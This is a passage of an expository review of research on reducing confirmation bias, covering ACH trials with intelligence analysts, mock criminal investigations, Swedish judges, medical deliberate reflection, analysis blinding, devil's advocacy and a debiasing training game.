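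Each case had a mirror image in which the same evidence pointed the other way, so a consistent person should have given mirror-image answers. ACH users' answers were off by 22 points on average and the control group's by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to evidence they had called worthless. A report they considered no better than a coin toss still affected their scores about a third as much as one they considered certain. The weighted version fixes the arithmetic in some examples, but it didn't make people's judgments more coherent in this experiment.

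Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the British Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from real intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which information arrived. Participants' judgments of credibility depended most on whether a source might be lying. The experiment was small and had only about a 45% chance of detecting a moderate benefit of half a standard deviation.

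Maegherman and colleagues (2020) tested ACH with 191 law students, who read about a suspect and then chose which further evidence to collect. One group learned ACH and the other only received information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and both rated the exonerating evidence as more important. The two groups' estimates of his guilt did not differ before or after they saw the new evidence. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100. Because the comparison group had also learned about bias, the trial can't show whether ACH is better than no training, but it suggests that the table adds little to a short warning about bias.

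Even the layout of the table may not be ideal. Researchers gave 161 students and staff at a British university a problem with two hypotheses. People who counted only supporting evidence would choose the first, and people who took account of contrary evidence would choose the second. Most people who saw Heuer's layout, with hypotheses as columns, chose the first, as did most of those who read the information as text. Most people who saw the hypotheses as rows chose the second. The study used a single problem and none of the participants had learned ACH, so the result is only a reason to test the layout further.

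### Were the analysts biased to begin with?

ACH can't remove a bias that analysts don't have, and two studies suggest that most don't rely on supporting evidence alone. In the British trial, Dhami and colleagues could tell how 20 of the untrained analysts combined the evidence, and only 4 of them used supporting evidence alone. In a later study of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets given similar problems, about 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% used only supporting evidence and 15% used only contrary evidence.

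The Dutch trial also tested how people responded when some of the evidence became less credible. Nearly all of those who weighed both supporting and contrary evidence changed their answer when they should have, compared with only a third of those who used contrary evidence alone. The second group had about nine people, so the figure is rough, but it is a bad sign for a method in which analysts count only contrary evidence.

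These figures don't show that analysts are unbiased. The Dutch participants received tables with the ratings already filled in, so they couldn't rate evidence they liked too generously. In the *Iowa* experiment, where people rated the evidence themselves, those with analysis experience gave more weight to evidence for what they already believed, though less so than the novices. Cheikes and colleagues also describe a study by Tolcott and others (1989), in which US Army analysts had to predict an enemy's route of attack. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight than supporting ones, and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception. Analysts' bias therefore seems to affect how they rate evidence more than whether they look at both sides, and in ACH the analyst still does the rating.

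None of these trials gave participants a reason to want a particular answer. A British analyst gains nothing if the prisoner is a Conda, and the "preferred" hypothesis in the *Iowa* experiment was the one a participant thought most likely. The trials tested confirmation bias, so they don't show how ACH affects motivated reasoning.

A table may not do much to restrain an analyst who wants a particular conclusion. She can leave a strong rival off the list, rate an awkward report −1 instead of −2, or delete it at the fourth step as unhelpful. But she has to write all this down, so a colleague who wants a different answer can challenge individual ratings. The table might therefore restrain her if someone else checks it. The nine British analysts whose conclusions didn't match their own tables show that filling one in is not enough.

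### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Mandel and colleagues got larger improvements by adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterwards. The first adjustment makes the probabilities add up to 100% while changing them as little as possible. If an analyst gives four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so each figure drops by 5 points to 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This adjustment reduced the average error in the tribe task from 23 points to 15. It helped the ACH group more, because their totals were further from 100%, and nearly eliminated the difference between the groups. Dividing each probability by the total is simpler and reduced the error slightly more, to 13 points.

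The second adjustment is to average several people's probabilities. Averaging all 50 analysts' probabilities after the first adjustment reduced the error to 9 points, 61% lower than at the start. Averaging just three people's probabilities gave most of the benefit.

These improvements are less impressive than they sound. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because random answers average about 25% for each tribe, which is never very far from the truth in this task. Someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have had an error of about 13 points, no worse than the typical analyst after correction. Someone who ignored all 12 clues and repeated the population shares would have had an error of about 10 points, almost matching the averaged answers of 50 analysts.

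Besides pulling answers towards the middle, averaging improved the ranking of the four tribes from most to least likely, and more so in larger groups. Averaging random answers didn't improve the ranking, so the analysts must have known something that was hard to see in any one person's answers.

An organisation with records of past forecasts and outcomes can also use them to correct its forecasts. Mandel and colleagues cite Mandel and Barnes (2014), which found that intelligence analysts' real forecasts were underconfident. Moving the forecasts away from 50% removed much of that error. Asking such analysts for counterarguments, which tends to lower confidence, could make their forecasts worse.

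Requiring each reviewer's probabilities to add up to 100% does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share, and neither does averaging their answers. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that a project is safe, but three reviewers all want it to go ahead and answer 55%, 60% and 65%. Each can give "unsafe" the remaining probability, so their totals are all 100%, and the average for "safe" is still 60%. Adding more reviewers with the same wish would only make the wrong figure look more reliable.

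## Does considering alternatives help detectives, judges and doctors?

The analysts in the ACH trials had no reason to prefer one answer, but detectives often do, because an investigation that only clears a suspect looks like a failure. A detective can also hold on to a theory just because she formed it early. In real cases, these two causes of bias are hard to tell apart.

*Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) describes a case in which five teenagers confessed in 1989 to raping and beating a woman who had been jogging in New York's Central Park. They quickly retracted their confessions and alleged that police had coerced them. A jury convicted all five, although no physical evidence or eyewitness linked them to the attack and the semen from the victim appeared to come from one man. In 2002 another man confessed, his DNA matched, and a judge later overturned the convictions. The lead prosecutor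 said she was still certain that the five were guilty. She suggested that the other man had finished an attack they had started, though none of them had mentioned a sixth attacker in his confession.

The prosecutor had DNA evidence for a rival interpretation, and she changed her theory just enough to accommodate it. An outsider can't tell whether someone who reacts this way wants to have been right or has become so used to a theory that alternatives are hard to see. Experiments can help distinguish these explanations because researchers control what participants have at stake.

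### A mock murder investigation

O'Brien put together a realistic police file on a shooting, with photo line-ups, ballistics reports and interviews with 22 witnesses, and told participants that it came from a real case. Early in the file, the evidence points to Bill Briggs, and nobody else looks like a plausible suspect. The victim had fired Briggs several months earlier, and he has no alibi. A shop clerk hesitantly identifies him as the man who bought cigarettes three blocks from the victim's home, 15 minutes before the shooting.

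The later evidence is mixed. Police find an unregistered gun of the right calibre in Briggs's home, and the clerk picks him out again. But the shooting happened about an hour later than police thought, so the cigarettes matter less and some other people's alibis no longer hold. The victim had about $1,100 worth of cocaine in his bedroom. His nephew has a gambling problem and stands to inherit half the victim's fortune. A man who doesn't look like Briggs has tried to pawn items like those missing from the house.

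O'Brien measured bias in several ways. Participants chose three of 25 leads for the police to follow (eight of the 25 concerned Briggs) and four of eight further reports to read. They explained how they interpreted the ambiguous evidence and took a memory test. Before and after reading the file, they also rated 14 general claims, such as that someone angry about being fired would probably cool off after a month if he had found another job. A participant who wanted the case against Briggs to be coherent might come to doubt that claim.

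In the first experiment, all 123 students named a suspect halfway through. Some expected to record a five-minute argument that others would rate for persuasiveness. Compared with students who had no such task, these students read the ambiguous evidence as more consistent with Briggs's guilt and suggested more leads about him. They also shifted their general opinions to fit the case against him. In a second experiment, 96 paid participants did not have to name a suspect, and the same pattern appeared on fewer measures.

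These participants were free to make a case against the nephew instead of Briggs. Little and Nunnari found that people took in information differently when they knew which side they would have to defend. O'Brien's results suggest that expecting to argue can have this effect even when people choose the side themselves. She thinks prosecutors are in a similar position, because they succeed by persuading a jury and have publicly committed themselves by bringing charges. However, none of her participants was a prosecutor.

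Maegherman (2023), in *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt*, discusses accountability as a remedy for tunnel vision, the usual name for confirmation bias about a suspect. O'Brien's experiments suggest that the effect of accountability depends on what people have to account for. Some of her participants expected an interview about whether they had followed an expert's procedures, and others expected a check on whether they had solved the case. Neither group differed from the control group. O'Brien cautions that they may not have felt accountable, and that those asked to follow good procedures had not been trained in them.

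### Reasons for innocence or more suspects?

O'Brien tested two remedies in a companion article from the same year, *Prime Suspect*. Students who named a suspect early in a mock investigation became biased towards confirming that person's guilt. Those she told to consider how their suspect could be innocent and to come up with counterarguments showed about as little bias as students who had not named anyone. Others who had to name two more suspects were as biased as those who had named only one.

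This is one of the most useful comparisons in the research on alternatives, because both remedies sound like good advice and only one worked. A likely reason is that a student can write down two more names without looking again at the evidence against the first. Suppose she thinks police had a 90% chance of finding a gun like this in Briggs's home if he is guilty and a 5% chance if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio is 18, which would take her from 50% to about 95% sure of his guilt. If she has to argue that he is innocent, she may realise that many people with a minor criminal record like his own such a gun, and raise the 5% to 30%. The ratio drops to 3, and she ends at 75%. Adding "the nephew" to a list of suspects doesn't make her revise either number. (The percentages are invented.)

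Another possible reason is that the extra suspects were implausible. Halfway through the file in *Recipe for Bias*, nobody but Briggs looked like a viable suspect. If the students in the companion study also had trouble finding viable alternatives, they could easily have dismissed the names they added. In that case, naming other suspects might work better when plausible ones are available.

Both explanations assume that students stuck to an early idea, not that they wanted a particular person to be guilty. Naming a suspect is only a mild commitment, and the students had nothing to lose by changing their minds. O'Brien found that expecting to persuade other people made bias worse, but she did not test whether arguing for the suspect's innocence would still help people who had that expectation. Such a test would have matched a prosecutor's situation more closely.

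### Police officers who know about another suspect

Police officers also judge evidence by whether it fits their theory. Ask, Rebelius and Granhag (2008) gave police recruits evidence that either fitted or contradicted their hypothesis that a suspect was guilty. When a witness's identification contradicted the hypothesis, recruits objected that ten metres was too far away for it to be reliable, but when it fitted, they said that anyone ought to be able to see what a person looks like from that distance.

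Telling police officers about another suspect may not change how incriminating they find the evidence. *Blindness to alternative scenarios in evidence evaluation* (Rassin, 2010) describes an earlier study by Ask and Granhag in which officers found the evidence equally incriminating whether or not they knew of an alternative suspect. Rassin found the same among a mixed group of police officers, prosecutors and judges. University students in his second study did not show this pattern.

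Some of this apparent blindness could be reasonable. Suppose a detective is 80% sure that a man is guilty (odds of 4 to 1). She then learns that someone else had threatened the victim, which she thinks is five times as likely if her suspect is innocent as if he is guilty. Her odds should drop to 0.8 to 1, or 44%. But her suspect's lack of an alibi is still just as incriminating, because the threat doesn't change how often innocent people spend the evening alone. If a witness saw a man in a red jacket and both suspects own one, however, she should now give the sighting much less weight. So unchanged ratings are a mistake only for evidence that the other suspect could also explain.

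An officer therefore has to compare each piece of evidence with both scenarios. Rassin (2018), in *Reducing tunnel vision with a pen‐and‐paper tool*, tested a form for making this comparison. Some participants only learned about an alternative scenario, while others also used the form to consider how well the same evidence supported each scenario, much like working along a row in ACH. The form showed promise.

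A later test with serving police officers found no benefit. Niccolson and Rassin (2024), in *The effect of confession evidence on conviction, and considering alternative scenarios*, gave 230 Dutch officers each one of three versions of a case. The first had strong evidence against the main suspect, and the second added a confession. In the third, the suspect also confessed, but officers had to consider how well each piece of evidence fitted both the main scenario and an alternative in which someone else committed the crime. The confession did not make officers more willing to convict, and considering the alternative did not make them less willing.

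This result is limited evidence against the technique. The researchers expected the confession to bias officers towards conviction, and considering the alternative to reduce that bias. But the confession had no measurable effect, so there was no measurable bias to reduce. The evidence against the suspect was also strong to begin with, so an officer who carefully compared it with a weak alternative should still think the suspect is guilty. A better test would include cases where the alternative is right and cases where it is wrong, and measure whether officers can tell them apart.

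### Swedish judges and a witness with a criminal record

For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues wrote to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and approached 738 lay judges through the courts' chief judges. Lay judges decide criminal cases alongside professionals but have no legal education. The researchers got usable answers from 239 professional and 372 lay judges.

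The judges read about a man accused of beating someone, who said he had acted in self-defence. One witness had recently served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. The judges had to say whether this made the witness less credible. The researchers randomly chose some of them to write down, before answering, why the conviction would affect his credibility and why it wouldn't.

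| Judges | Conviction not relevant | Somewhat relevant | Clearly or strongly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 professionals, no reasons | 76% | 20% | 5% |
| 96 professionals, reasons for and against | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 201 lay judges, no reasons | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| 171 lay judges, reasons for and against | 61% | 30% | 8% |

Giving reasons made almost no difference, although seven professional judges in the control group thought the conviction clearly or strongly relevant, compared with none of those who gave reasons. Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that giving reasons made professional judges treat the conviction as less relevant, which they call weak evidence. For lay judges the probability was 38%, so a small effect in the wrong direction was somewhat more likely.

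Even the weak result for professionals may be partly due to who replied. Far fewer judges replied in the group that had to give reasons, and the researchers excluded anyone in that group who left the reasons blank. The judges who wrote reasons may already have been more careful than the rest.

Zenker and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect as small as theirs would take 12,994,712 participants. They probably misplaced a decimal point, because the standard formula gives about 12,995 for the effect size they report. Even that is nearly 20 times the number of professional judges they wrote to.

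Most judges already thought the conviction irrelevant, so a remedy could not have improved their answers much. It is also unclear which answers were biased, since a conviction for arms trafficking might be relevant to a witness's honesty. The researchers did not set a correct answer in advance and treated a difference between the two groups as the sign of bias, so the study can't show whether anyone became more accurate.

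Asking for reasons on both sides may also have a weaker effect than asking for counterarguments. In the German election experiment by Mussweiler and colleagues, students shifted their estimates in whichever direction they had to argue. A judge who writes a good reason for each side is pushed in both directions and may end up with her original view.

### Differential diagnosis

Doctors learn to consider rival interpretations as part of their ordinary work. They make a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and narrow it down by examining the patient and ordering tests. Unlike a detective with a list of suspects, a doctor knows from medicine roughly what to expect under each condition.

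The table shows how this could work for a breathless patient whose doctor first suspects pneumonia. The doctor hears crackling in the lungs, and the patient has no fever. The numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that the two findings are independent among patients with the same condition.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Blood clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the findings | 60% | 30% | 10% |
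| Chance of crackles with this condition | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of no fever with this condition | 25% | 90% | 80% |
| Probability after hearing crackles | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Probability after both findings | 35% | 63% | 2% |

The crackles are just as likely with heart failure as with pneumonia, and they raise the probability of pneumonia only because they make a clot less likely. A doctor who thinks only about pneumonia may still feel that they confirm her diagnosis. The missing fever is the more important finding, but it is easy to overlook because it is an absence. Criminal investigators face the same problem. In experiments by Eerland, Rassin and others in 2012, people remembered and used the presence of fingerprints more readily than their absence.

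Knowing how to make a differential diagnosis does not protect doctors from bias. O'Brien summarises research in which physicians came up with only a few hypotheses, often failed to adjust for new information, and treated findings that fitted several conditions as support for the one they favoured.

Silvia Mamede and her colleagues developed a stricter procedure called deliberate reflection, described in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*. A doctor reads the case and gives an initial diagnosis. She then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. Next, she thinks of alternative diagnoses and makes the same three lists for each. Unlike the official version of ACH, deliberate reflection keeps the supporting evidence, and it has a separate step for absent findings like the missing fever.

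### Does deliberate reflection improve diagnoses?

Two reviews of ways to improve doctors' reasoning ranked deliberate reflection among the most effective and consistently successful, according to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, note that reflection had improved accuracy in internal medicine and general practice. Researchers can count correct answers in these diagnostic studies, unlike in the legal experiments.

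Not every trial has found a benefit. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, had 186 fourth- and fifth-year students diagnose fictional cases. Some gave their first impressions, and others used a short or long guided reflection process, in which they generated alternative diagnoses and gathered evidence for and against them. Neither version made students more accurate.

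Participants' knowledge may explain some of the disagreement. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes a study in which Mamede and colleagues compared medical students with residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. Deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases, but students did worse. In another of Mamede's studies, reflection helped internal medicine residents correct errors caused by availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, perhaps after a recent similar case.

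This makes sense if the benefit comes from comparing findings with each condition. A student who doesn't know that heart failure can cause crackles will gain little from adding it to her list. She may even abandon a correct first impression because she can't tell which objections to it are serious.

Experience seems to have had the opposite effect in the police studies, where students responded to an alternative suspect and professionals didn't. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the contrast is only suggestive. One difference is that deliberate reflection makes a doctor apply her knowledge to each alternative, whereas the officers were only told that another suspect existed. The students' response wasn't necessarily better, since some of the evidence should have counted as much as before.

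Reflection may not work by reducing bias. According to the emergency medicine review, residents may have improved only because they had more time to assess the case. Researchers could test this by giving another group the same extra time without asking for alternatives. The result would matter to hospitals, because a second look at a difficult case is easier to organise than a full set of lists.

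The same review reports that hospital doctors who used a guided reflection tool to look back at readmissions changed how they planned discharges, and that fewer patients returned within 30 days. The improvement came from better discharge planning, so it doesn't show that reflection made the doctors' diagnoses more accurate.

### An early theory or a wish to close the case?

The medical trials are mainly about doctors sticking to their early hypotheses. A doctor reading a fictional case has no reason to hope for pneumonia over heart failure, though at work she might prefer a diagnosis that means she hasn't made a mistake. Police work more often combines sticking to an early hypothesis with wanting a particular answer, because an investigator's first theory is usually that someone is guilty, which is also the answer that closes the case.

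Marksteiner and colleagues (2010) tried to separate them in a study of police trainees. Some trainees started with the hypothesis that a suspect was guilty, and others with the hypothesis that he was innocent. Those who started with the guilt hypothesis rated further evidence as more reliable when it was incriminating than when it was exonerating. Those who started with the innocence hypothesis rated both kinds about equally.

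If trainees had only been sticking to their first idea, the second group should have favoured evidence of innocence. A wish to close the case could explain why they didn't, because it would strengthen the bias of trainees who started with guilt and offset the bias of those who started with innocence. But trainees may also have believed, perhaps correctly, that people the police investigate are usually guilty. That belief would produce the same pattern even if trainees had no wish to close the case.

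Research on the severity of the crime is no clearer. People might want a culprit more badly after a murder than after a theft. In *Let's find the evidence* (Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers, 2010), law students choosing further investigations showed a stronger preference for incriminating evidence when the crime was more severe. O'Brien found no clear effect of severity on confirmation bias in her research with students.

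Time pressure can make investigators more attached to an early theory without giving them a new reason to want it to be true. Ask and Granhag (2007) found that investigators under time pressure stuck more closely to their initial beliefs and gave less weight to later evidence. Considering alternatives takes time, so it may be hardest to do when investigators most need it.

### What the successful versions have in common

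O'Brien's arguments for innocence, Rassin's form and deliberate reflection all require people to reexamine evidence they have already seen and consider how it would look if their first answer were wrong. Naming extra suspects and merely hearing about one don't require this, and both had little effect. Evaluators should therefore have to explain the existing evidence under the rival interpretation, rather than just list alternatives in a box for "other possibilities considered".

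Going back to the evidence is not enough, since the Dutch police officers did so item by item and their conclusions didn't change. Considering alternatives also helps only when evaluators have made an error it can correct and know enough to recognise it. The residents met both conditions on complex cases. The Swedish judges mostly gave the conviction no weight to begin with, so they had little to correct, and the medical students may have known too little to use their alternatives well.

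People in the successful studies could also change their minds without losing anything. A student could simply drop Briggs as her suspect, and a resident who corrected a diagnosis on paper was doing what the exercise asked. But a prosecutor who drops a charge has to admit publicly that she accused the wrong person, and no experiment reviewed here tested whether listing reasons for a suspect's innocence would help someone in her position.

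## Do blinding, critics or training work better?

A prosecutor who has publicly accused someone has a reason to resist any alternative she is told to consider. Some other remedies depend less on her cooperation. Blinding keeps biasing information from the evaluator, and a critic argues for the rival interpretation in her place. Training, given before people have a case to defend, teaches them to look for contrary evidence.

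### Releasing a case file in stages

A fingerprint examiner may see more similarities between a smudged mark and a suspect's print if she knows that the suspect has confessed. Itiel Dror and other forensic researchers recommend sequential unmasking, in which she gets the file in stages. She studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before she sees the suspect's print. She learns about the confession last or not at all. If she later changes her description of the mark to fit the print, her notes will show it.

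This prevents double counting. As an invented example, suppose the fingerprint similarities are three times as probable if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, a confession is five times as probable, and the two are independent. A court that starts with a 20% probability of guilt, or odds of 0.25, should multiply the odds by 3 and by 5 to get 3.75, a probability of 79%. But if the examiner lets the confession influence her and reports a ratio of 15, the court will multiply by the confession's 5 again and reach 95%. The examiner may be right to think the suspect guilty, but the court needs her to report only how much the fingerprint adds to the evidence.

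Part of the case for sequential unmasking comes from experiments on the problem it addresses, such as the one with police recruits and the witness ten metres away. To test the remedy itself, researchers would have to compare examiners who work in stages with examiners who see everything at once, using prints whose true source is known.

Hiding information can also remove context the examiner needs. A mark on a curved bottle may be distorted, and an examiner who doesn't know where it came from could mistake the distortion for a real difference. Someone else therefore has to read the whole file and decide what the examiner should see, which takes time, and that person's biases could affect the decision.

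Many evaluators can't work blind. A doctor needs the patient's history to know how common each disease is among similar patients, and an intelligence analyst has to combine all the information. A detective who has already formed a theory can't blind herself to it. An organisation can sometimes split the work, so that one person judges a single item blind and another combines that judgment with the rest of the evidence.

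### Analysing data without seeing the result

Scientists may look harder for errors in their code when they dislike the result. In *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) call this "biased debugging". Mahoney's reviewers did much the same with the error in his manuscript.

Analysis blinding divides the work between two people. A data manager alters the real data to remove the effect of interest, often by shuffling the outcomes among participants. The analyst uses the altered data to write the whole analysis, registers it, and only then receives the real data. In a study of whether naps improve memory, the analyst could see that 12 people had failed a comprehension question and decide whether to exclude them without knowing whether that would make naps look better.

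Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen recommend this after running three replications in a large project that repeated online experiments published between 2015 and 2018. The original researchers could comment on the plans before data collection, but many of their objections came only after they had seen the results. Some were about participants who dropped out or failed comprehension checks, and others were about coding errors, including errors in the original researchers' own scripts. These objections could be reasonable, but by then both sides knew whether the replication had succeeded. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen propose showing the original researchers the blinded data and the finished analysis first, so that they can object without knowing which side the objection will help.

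They also cite their 2023 study with Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, which found that analysts who used blinding departed from their plans less often than analysts who relied on preregistration (registering a plan in advance). The analysts who used blinding had already seen the quirks of the data when they settled their plans, so they had fewer surprises later. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the blinded analysts reached more accurate conclusions.

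Shuffling works only for some questions. It hides whether people who napped remembered more than people who didn't, but it leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so it can't hide the average score. Blinding also can't resolve disagreements about what counts as a fair test. Some of the original researchers in the replication project argued that the pool of online participants had changed too much for the new data to be comparable, and Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen accept that no treatment of the data would resolve this.

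### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

If the evaluator has to see all the information, someone else can argue against her view. The Catholic Church formalised this in 1587, when it began having a "devil's advocate" argue against each candidate for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who tells this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), doubts that assigning someone to disagree brings the benefits of disagreement.

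She and three graduate students tested this with groups of four who decided how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. The participants were separated by partitions and communicated by computer. They could choose from eight ranges, and everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then read scripted messages that appeared to come from the others. In some groups, everybody agreed with the participant. In others, one person argued for high compensation, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

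Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides more evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than the sincere-dissenter group did.

Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate makes people convince themselves that they were right all along. That goes a little further than the comparison she describes between two kinds of critic. To show that a devil's advocate does harm, she would need to show that people defended their position more with a devil's advocate than with no critic. There was also no correct amount of compensation, so balanced thoughts would not necessarily have led to a better award.

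A later experiment tested whether it matters if a devil's advocate believes what she is saying. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and in every condition with a critic, an accomplice of the researchers typed the same scripted objections. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In the others, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either knew that she agreed with her assigned position, knew that she disagreed with it, or didn't know what she thought. The sincere dissenter led people to come up with more solutions, but the devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when the group knew that she agreed with her assigned position.

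This result is surprising because the only difference between the sincere dissenter and the believing devil's advocate was the experimenter's request. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they can't change that person's mind. If so, listeners have to feel that the disagreement is real, and better arguments won't compensate if they don't. The same doubt applies to debates in which AI systems argue for assigned answers. But the researchers counted and rated solutions to an open-ended problem, and people judging whether a claim is true may respond differently.

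In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied which information people look for, which is closer to an evaluator's work. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually favoured the same option, while in others one member had favoured a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the favoured option. The disagreement seems to have worked partly by making groups less confident.

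An organisation can copy this design by asking evaluators for private verdicts and then bringing together people who disagree, so nobody has to pretend to disagree. That won't help if the evaluators all want the same answer. A sincere critic may also be biased because she has a side to argue, like the participants in Little and Nunnari's second experiment. Her bias matters less if someone else makes the decision.

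### Should the critic offer an alternative?

A devil's advocate can attack a plan without proposing an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a related technique, the critic must also offer a counterproposal. That is closer to offering a rival interpretation, because the group must compare two accounts instead of defending one.

In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to come up with a plan. They may have taken longer because a group facing only objections has to repair its first plan, while a group given a counterproposal already has the start of a second. Because there were so few groups and both techniques involve a critic, the study provides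 little evidence about whether either is better than ordinary discussion.

People can also criticise their own decisions more seriously than in a quick devil's advocate exercise. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth describes a company that chooses a stock to buy, then has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and answer questions about it. Nemeth compares the result to "a clone of authentic dissent". The exercise resembles O'Brien's instruction to argue for a suspect's innocence, which worked with students, but a description of one company's practice doesn't show that the memo improves its investments.

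### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree run an experiment together. Both sides agree in advance on the method and on what each possible result would mean. This makes it harder for the side whose prediction fails to dismiss the study as flawed afterwards.

Suppose Ana and Ben have rival theories and, before an experiment, each estimates how likely an effect is to appear under each theory. In this invented example, Ana says 80% if her theory is right and 20% if Ben's is, a likelihood ratio of 4 in her favour. Ben says 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5. They disagree about how strongly the effect would support Ana's theory, but both have said in advance that it would. If Ben had waited for the result, he could have called the experiment worthless, a ratio of 1.

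The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published such a collaboration in 2001, on how people misjudge the probability that two things are both true. They presented it as a new way to resolve scientific disputes. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged an earlier example, in which Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed, had worked with Edwin Locke to design decisive experiments. In these collaborations both sides helped design the experiments, which is useful even if neither side gives up its theory.

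Agreeing on plans in advance may not prevent every dispute. In the replication project described by Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, which was not a full adversarial collaboration, the original researchers saw the plans beforehand, but disputes still arose over problems that nobody had anticipated. Ana and Ben could guard against this by settling such problems on blinded data before they look at the result.

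### A detective game and a racing team

Early courses on bias often improved people's answers to problems like those they had practised, but tended not to help with new problems unless the training was long or people knew they were being tested. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether business students would use what they had learned without a reminder.

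The training is a computer game that takes 80 to 100 minutes. Players search for a missing neighbour whose employer, a drug company, is involved in fraud. They make decisions that tend to reveal bias, and after each episode they get feedback on their mistakes, advice on avoiding them, and practice problems. In one kind of problem, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour turns out well, and the player has to test whether the honey was the reason. Many people would bake another cake with honey. The game teaches players to leave the honey out and keep the other ingredients the same.

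Students at HEC Paris, a French business school, also did an apparently unrelated exercise in one of their courses. They had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. The case is modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The rewards make racing look attractive, but the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather.

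To see the danger, students had to compare a graph of the races with engine failures with a graph of the races without them. Imagine seven failures, three in cold weather and four in warm. Temperature doesn't seem to matter much. But if all 17 races without a failure took place in warm weather, the engine failed in three out of three cold races and only four out of 21 warm ones. A student who looks only at the failures will miss this. (These counts are invented.)

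Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The trained students had played an average of 18 days earlier. Those who had played more than six weeks before the case did not do significantly worse than those who had played within the previous 11 days. However, the longer-gap group had only 57 people, so the study could have missed some fading of the training's effect.

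### How much did the game help?

The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019) reports that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the wrong answer, but the paper's own figures show a reduction of about 19%. The wrong answer was chosen by 72.2% of untrained students and 58.8% of trained students, a difference of 13.4 percentage points. The version of the abstract on the Association for Psychological Science website gives 19%, but Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) repeat the 29% in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all*. Training 100 students would lead about 13 more of them to withdraw from the race, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 25.

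Sellier and colleagues did not preregister the study or randomly assign students to groups. Students chose their own game sessions, so better decision makers might have chosen earlier ones. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for grades and other differences. They also compared students who played the day before the case, 50% of whom chose to race, with students who played the day after, 85.7% of whom did. That comparison makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but it includes only 50 people.

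Excessive caution is harder to rule out, because the right answer in this case was also the cautious one. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but Sellier and colleagues showed that this difference did not explain the effect. However, people can become more cautious without reporting less confidence. A second case in which the team *should* race would show whether the game had improved students' judgment or only made them more reluctant to take risks.

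In their written explanations, students who had played the game gave fewer arguments for racing than those who had not, averaging 1.45 compared with 2.07. They did not give significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. So the game seems to have made students less inclined to build a case for the attractive option, but there is little sign that it made them better at thinking of the alternative. Sellier and colleagues caution that students may have written their reasons after deciding.

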